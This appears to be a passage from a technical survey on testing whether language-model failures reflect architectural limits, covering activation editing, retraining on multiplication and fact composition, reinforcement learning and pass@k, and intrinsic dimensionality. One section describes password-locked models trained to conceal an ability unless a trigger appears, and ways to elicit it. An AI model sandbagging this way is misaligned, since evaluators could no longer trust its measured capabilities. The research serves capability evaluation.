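This suggests that calculation competes with other contents of the workspace. But the experiment compares only one extra task with two, so it cannot show how much load makes the model fail. It also measures whether the answer appears in the lens, without asking the model to report it. To measure capacity, testers would have to ask questions that require more and more unrelated results at once, and check whether the model's answers become wrong when the results start to drop out of the lens.

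### Missing information and unused information

Reading and editing activations together can identify some information that a model has but does not use. The table gives the main outcomes:

| Reading | Effect of editing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The result is present | The answer changes as predicted | The model uses the result |
| The result is present | The answer stays the same | The model does not use it, or uses another copy |
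| The reader finds nothing | No test of this kind is possible | The result is missing, or the reader cannot detect it |

Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the lens found the word "Spanish" in the model's activations in every version of the task. When they replaced that word with "French" in the activations, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so the continuation did not depend on the word the lens had found.

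Failure to find information is harder to interpret. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right places, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, the number appeared in the lens, and changing it changed the answer. The model had already been using the length to break lines, in a form that the lens did not detect.

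Researchers can investigate why a model failed a question by inserting the intermediate result that seems to be missing. If a model cannot name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", they can add the component for "Lennon" in an early layer. A correct answer would show that the remaining layers can find Lennon's spouse, so the original failure came from identifying Lennon too late or not at all. If the answer is still wrong, the model may be unable to find the spouse, or the researchers may have inserted the component in the wrong layer or in a form the model cannot use.

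## Retraining as a test of whether a limit is fixed

Inserting a missing result into a model's activations can show why the model failed a question, but not whether it could learn to answer without help. To find out, researchers train the model further, or train a new one with the same architecture, and repeat the test.

One training run that gets past a limit proves that the architecture did not impose it, as long as the test conditions stay the same. A failed run proves much less, because a solution may be expressible but not learnable. It is expressible if some setting of the weights carries it out, and learnable if training can reach that setting. Training may miss an expressible solution because the examples give too little evidence of it, because the objective rewards only the final answer, or because the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, gets stuck on a poorer solution.

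### Multiplication without written steps

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) taught GPT-2 Small to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. The task had looked like a clear limit because GPT-4 got only 4 per cent of these products right without written steps. GPT-2 Small is a much older model, with 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

The researchers first trained the model to write out the partial products before the answer. Then they deleted the written steps from the training examples, starting from the left and removing eight more tokens on each pass through the data, until only the question and the answer remained. For comparison, they trained the same model on questions and answers alone.

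| Digits in each number | GPT-2 Small, answers only | GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | GPT-4, no written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 4% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 0% |

Both versions of GPT-2 Small had the same architecture and wrote nothing before the answer, so a lack of layers cannot explain the failures in the answers-only column. A model with 12 layers learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps, which take 246 tokens. This does not conflict with the theoretical bounds on depth, because a model can compute partial products in parallel. The test was also easier than one with a one-token answer, because the model wrote the product one digit at a time, from right to left, and had another forward pass for each digit.

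The method stopped working at 11-digit multiplication, where GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written steps. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. But they also cite earlier work by Shen and colleagues, who mixed short and long problems in training and got GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. The failure therefore probably came from the training.

Success could also depend on the random seed and the training settings. Deng and colleagues ran the nine-digit training twice with different seeds, and only one run learned the task. On seven-digit numbers, training failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. A researcher who had seen only a failed run might have concluded that a 12-layer model cannot multiply numbers of that length.

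### Why training on answers alone fails

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with an even smaller model and examined what it had learned. They trained a model with two layers and four attention heads from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. It got every test product right when they gradually removed the steps during training, but fewer than 1 per cent when they trained it on answers alone. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better on answers alone.

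The difficulty comes from how the digits of a product depend on one another. If *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then

running sum *ĉₖ* = (sum of all *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from the previous digit.

The last digit of the running sum *ĉₖ* goes into the product, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the first running sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The next is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The last is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408.

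When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on ten products of digits, four directly and six through the carry. The model trained on answers alone quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, but almost no complete answers.

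The successful model used its first layer to multiply pairs of digits and store the results at earlier tokens. Its second layer then collected the products it needed for the next digit. Bai and colleagues tested whether the other model had failed only because it never found such a method. They added a second training objective, so that the model had to predict each digit and also encode the running sum in its second layer in a form that a linear probe could read. It then reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing any written steps.

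In this experiment, a two-layer model succeeded with the extra objective, while a 12-layer model failed without it. The training objective therefore caused the failure, although the remedy is specific to multiplication and tells the model which intermediate result to compute. Training on answers alone can also sometimes succeed. Deng and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent accuracy on four-digit numbers this way.

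*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) traces the difficulty of multiplication to writing numbers in a line. If the products of the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of the calculation needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. This suggests that the load of a multiplication depends on how the numbers are laid out, but the network is not a transformer, so its success does not establish what a transformer can learn.

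### Learning to combine facts

Training can also stop too early. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The facts had the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data also included many combined facts, such as the birth year of Barack's wife. The researchers then tested the model on combinations they had left out.

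After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned almost all the training examples but got at most 9 per cent of the new combinations right. Wang and colleagues kept training the model for about 50 times as long, and it then got nearly all of them right. Generalising long after memorising the training examples is known as grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain it by how much the model has to store. The training data contained about 40,000 separate facts and 274,000 combined ones, so memorising everything meant storing about 314,000 facts. A model that looks up one fact and then another needs at most two copies of the separate facts, or 80,000. Training slowly favours the solution that stores less. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of combined facts to 18 for every separate one, the model generalised almost as soon as it had learned the examples.

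However, even after two million training steps, the model never learned to combine the 5 per cent of facts that had appeared only separately in training. The model looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and training did not push it to store a fact in the upper layers unless some example used the fact there. This is the same problem of layer order that Biran and colleagues suspected in ordinary language models.

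The architecture contributes to this failure but does not make it inevitable, since the same eight layers combined the other facts almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues improved the results by making layers share their weights, as looped models do. The model also had no such difficulty comparing two entities, for example by age. It could look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough.

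### Invented facts in existing models

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested whether fine-tuning could teach existing models to combine new facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born. Because the people were fictional, the models could not have seen the answer in pre-training.

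| How the model learned the two facts | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | no better than chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | above chance |
| Both invented, supplied in the prompt | above chance |
| One invented, the other known from pre-training | about 20% correct |

The four models in the first experiment, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could recall the separate facts and combine them in writing. Their training included the combined questions and answers for 450 chains, but only the separate facts for the other 243, which were used as the test. Wang and colleagues' model failed under the same condition.

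If layer order were the only problem, about half of the chains should have worked, because their first fact would by chance be in an earlier layer than the second. The researchers also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into its lower layers and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed. The staged training also made the model worse at recalling the separate facts, so this is not a clean test of the layer-order explanation.

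Success with facts from the same document is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model may have learned a direct link between Russ and Showing. The mixed experiment rules this out. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and had to name the language's creator. It recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered roughly 64 per cent of the questions correctly. It achieved about a third of that, which still shows that its architecture can combine two facts in one forward pass.

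It is not clear why the model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts. The study suggests that a model may represent "Hay" differently when the name is the answer to one question than when it is the starting point for another. But that mismatch should also affect the mixed questions, and the researchers were surprised that the model could answer them. Perhaps the real facts appeared in many more ways during pre-training than the invented ones did during fine-tuning.

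### Recovering an ability or teaching it

A model that improves after fine-tuning may have learned something from the new examples, or it may already have had the ability and not used it. In the second case, the fine-tuning elicited the ability, the way a better prompt can.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance. They trained each model to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning the model without the password.

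A single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming, but it took a few hundred on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter.

The amount and content of the training data help to distinguish recovering an ability from teaching it. A single program cannot teach a model to code, so a large improvement after one example must come mostly from what the model already knew. Training on questions from one group of MMLU subjects often restored performance on other groups, even when each group had its own password. The answers to 512 four-option questions contain at most 1,024 bits of information, while the answers to the roughly 3,100 test questions contain about 6,200, so the examples could not have supplied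 the knowledge that the test required.

By both criteria, Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply, since they trained it on 808,000 problems with worked steps. Cases between these extremes, such as fine-tuning on several thousand worked solutions, are harder to judge. A tester could run the same fine-tuning on a similar model known to lack the ability. If that model improves as much, both models probably learned the ability from the examples.

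Fine-tuning can also fail to recover an ability the model has. When the examples came from Llama 7B, which performed worse than the locked models could with the password, the fine-tuned models did better than Llama but often remained far below their performance with the password. Reinforcement learning needed only a way to check answers, not examples, and it recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that few of its answers were correct and could be rewarded.

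Real abilities may be harder to recover than these artificial ones. Greenblatt and colleagues made their main locked models by fine-tuning pre-trained models. They separately trained small models from scratch. Those that learned to hide the ability from the start needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as those that first learned the task and then learned to hide it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

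Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it teaches models new ways to reason or only makes them use existing ones more often.

They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

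For example, a model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts (its pass@1) has a pass@128 of 72 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large *k*. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one 80 per cent of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 rises from 10 to 40 per cent. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

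In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent as training continued, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

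Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not give these models new ways to reason. They also found that a base model gave high probability to its trained version's solutions, although they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which uses solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model for both small and large *k*.

With many attempts, however, some correct answers will be guesses. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer would exclude these guesses.

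Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand for the problems that models solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on the AIME. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore does not explain the whole result, but six problems are too few to show how much guessing matters on the hardest mathematics.

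Their results also cover only certain kinds of training. When they sampled 32 solutions per problem during training instead of eight, pass@k improved slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. They left open whether much more training would change this.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raises both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve. A teacher provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning then reinforces the new solution methods. Because the teacher supplies reasoning that the model did not produce, the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation and does not show that reinforcement learning alone could have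 discovered the same solution methods.

Whether reinforcement learning increases a model's capacity depends partly on the required success rate. If training raises the model's success rate on problems of a certain size from 10 to 80 per cent, its capacity is higher when the standard is success in half of all attempts. When one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is enough, its capacity may be unchanged or lower. Either way, the base model's pass@256 is not an architectural limit, because a distilled model with the same architecture can exceed it.

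### How many parameters a strategy needs

Fine-tuning can also show how much a model has to change to learn a strategy. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured this by limiting the number of parameters that training could adjust. They kept each original weight matrix *W*₀ fixed and trained two smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

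*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

If *W*₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. The smallest possible *B* is one column of 1,000 numbers and the smallest possible *A* is one row of 1,000 numbers, so training adjusts only 2,000 numbers. Larger *B* and *A* allow more complicated changes. The intrinsic dimension of a strategy is the fewest adjustable parameters the model needs to reach a chosen accuracy on its training problems.

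Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on the same GSM8K problems with 14 different styles of solution. The required accuracy was 63 per cent. These six styles show the range, with accuracy averaged over six test sets:

| Solutions in the training data | Adjustable parameters needed | Test accuracy after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A program, which a computer then runs | 1.49 million | 46% |
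| An explanation of any length by Gemma 3 27B | 2.05 million | 42% |
| An explanation in one or two sentences | 3.92 million | 33% |
| Brief equations | 533 million | 22% |
| Filler text and the answer | 2,730 million | 8% |
| The answer only | 5,246 million | 7% |

Across all 14 styles, those that needed fewer parameters generally led to higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. In the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the correlation was 0.75. The parameter count for answers alone is larger than the whole model's because, at their largest, *B* and *A* together contain more numbers than the matrix they modify.

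With that many adjustable parameters, the model could reach 63 per cent on its training problems without writing any reasoning. But after full fine-tuning on answers alone, it solved only 15 per cent of new GSM8K problems, so it had probably memorised many of the training answers. A retraining experiment therefore has to test the model on new problems to show that a limit has moved.

Training on written steps did not always make a task easier to learn. On a group of tasks that included rotating coloured cubes and counting rectangles, training on answers alone gave the best accuracy of the four styles tested. It needed only 0.4 million parameters, compared with 3.92 million for training on explanations by Gemma 3 27B.

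A strategy that needs few new parameters is probably close to something the model can already do, so the number needed may help to distinguish recovering an existing ability from teaching a new one. But that number also depends on the quality of the examples. It rose from 3.92 million to 2,730 million when half of the short explanations led to wrong answers. It also depends on how much work each style of example leaves to the model. The number for programs is low partly because a computer does the arithmetic when it runs them.
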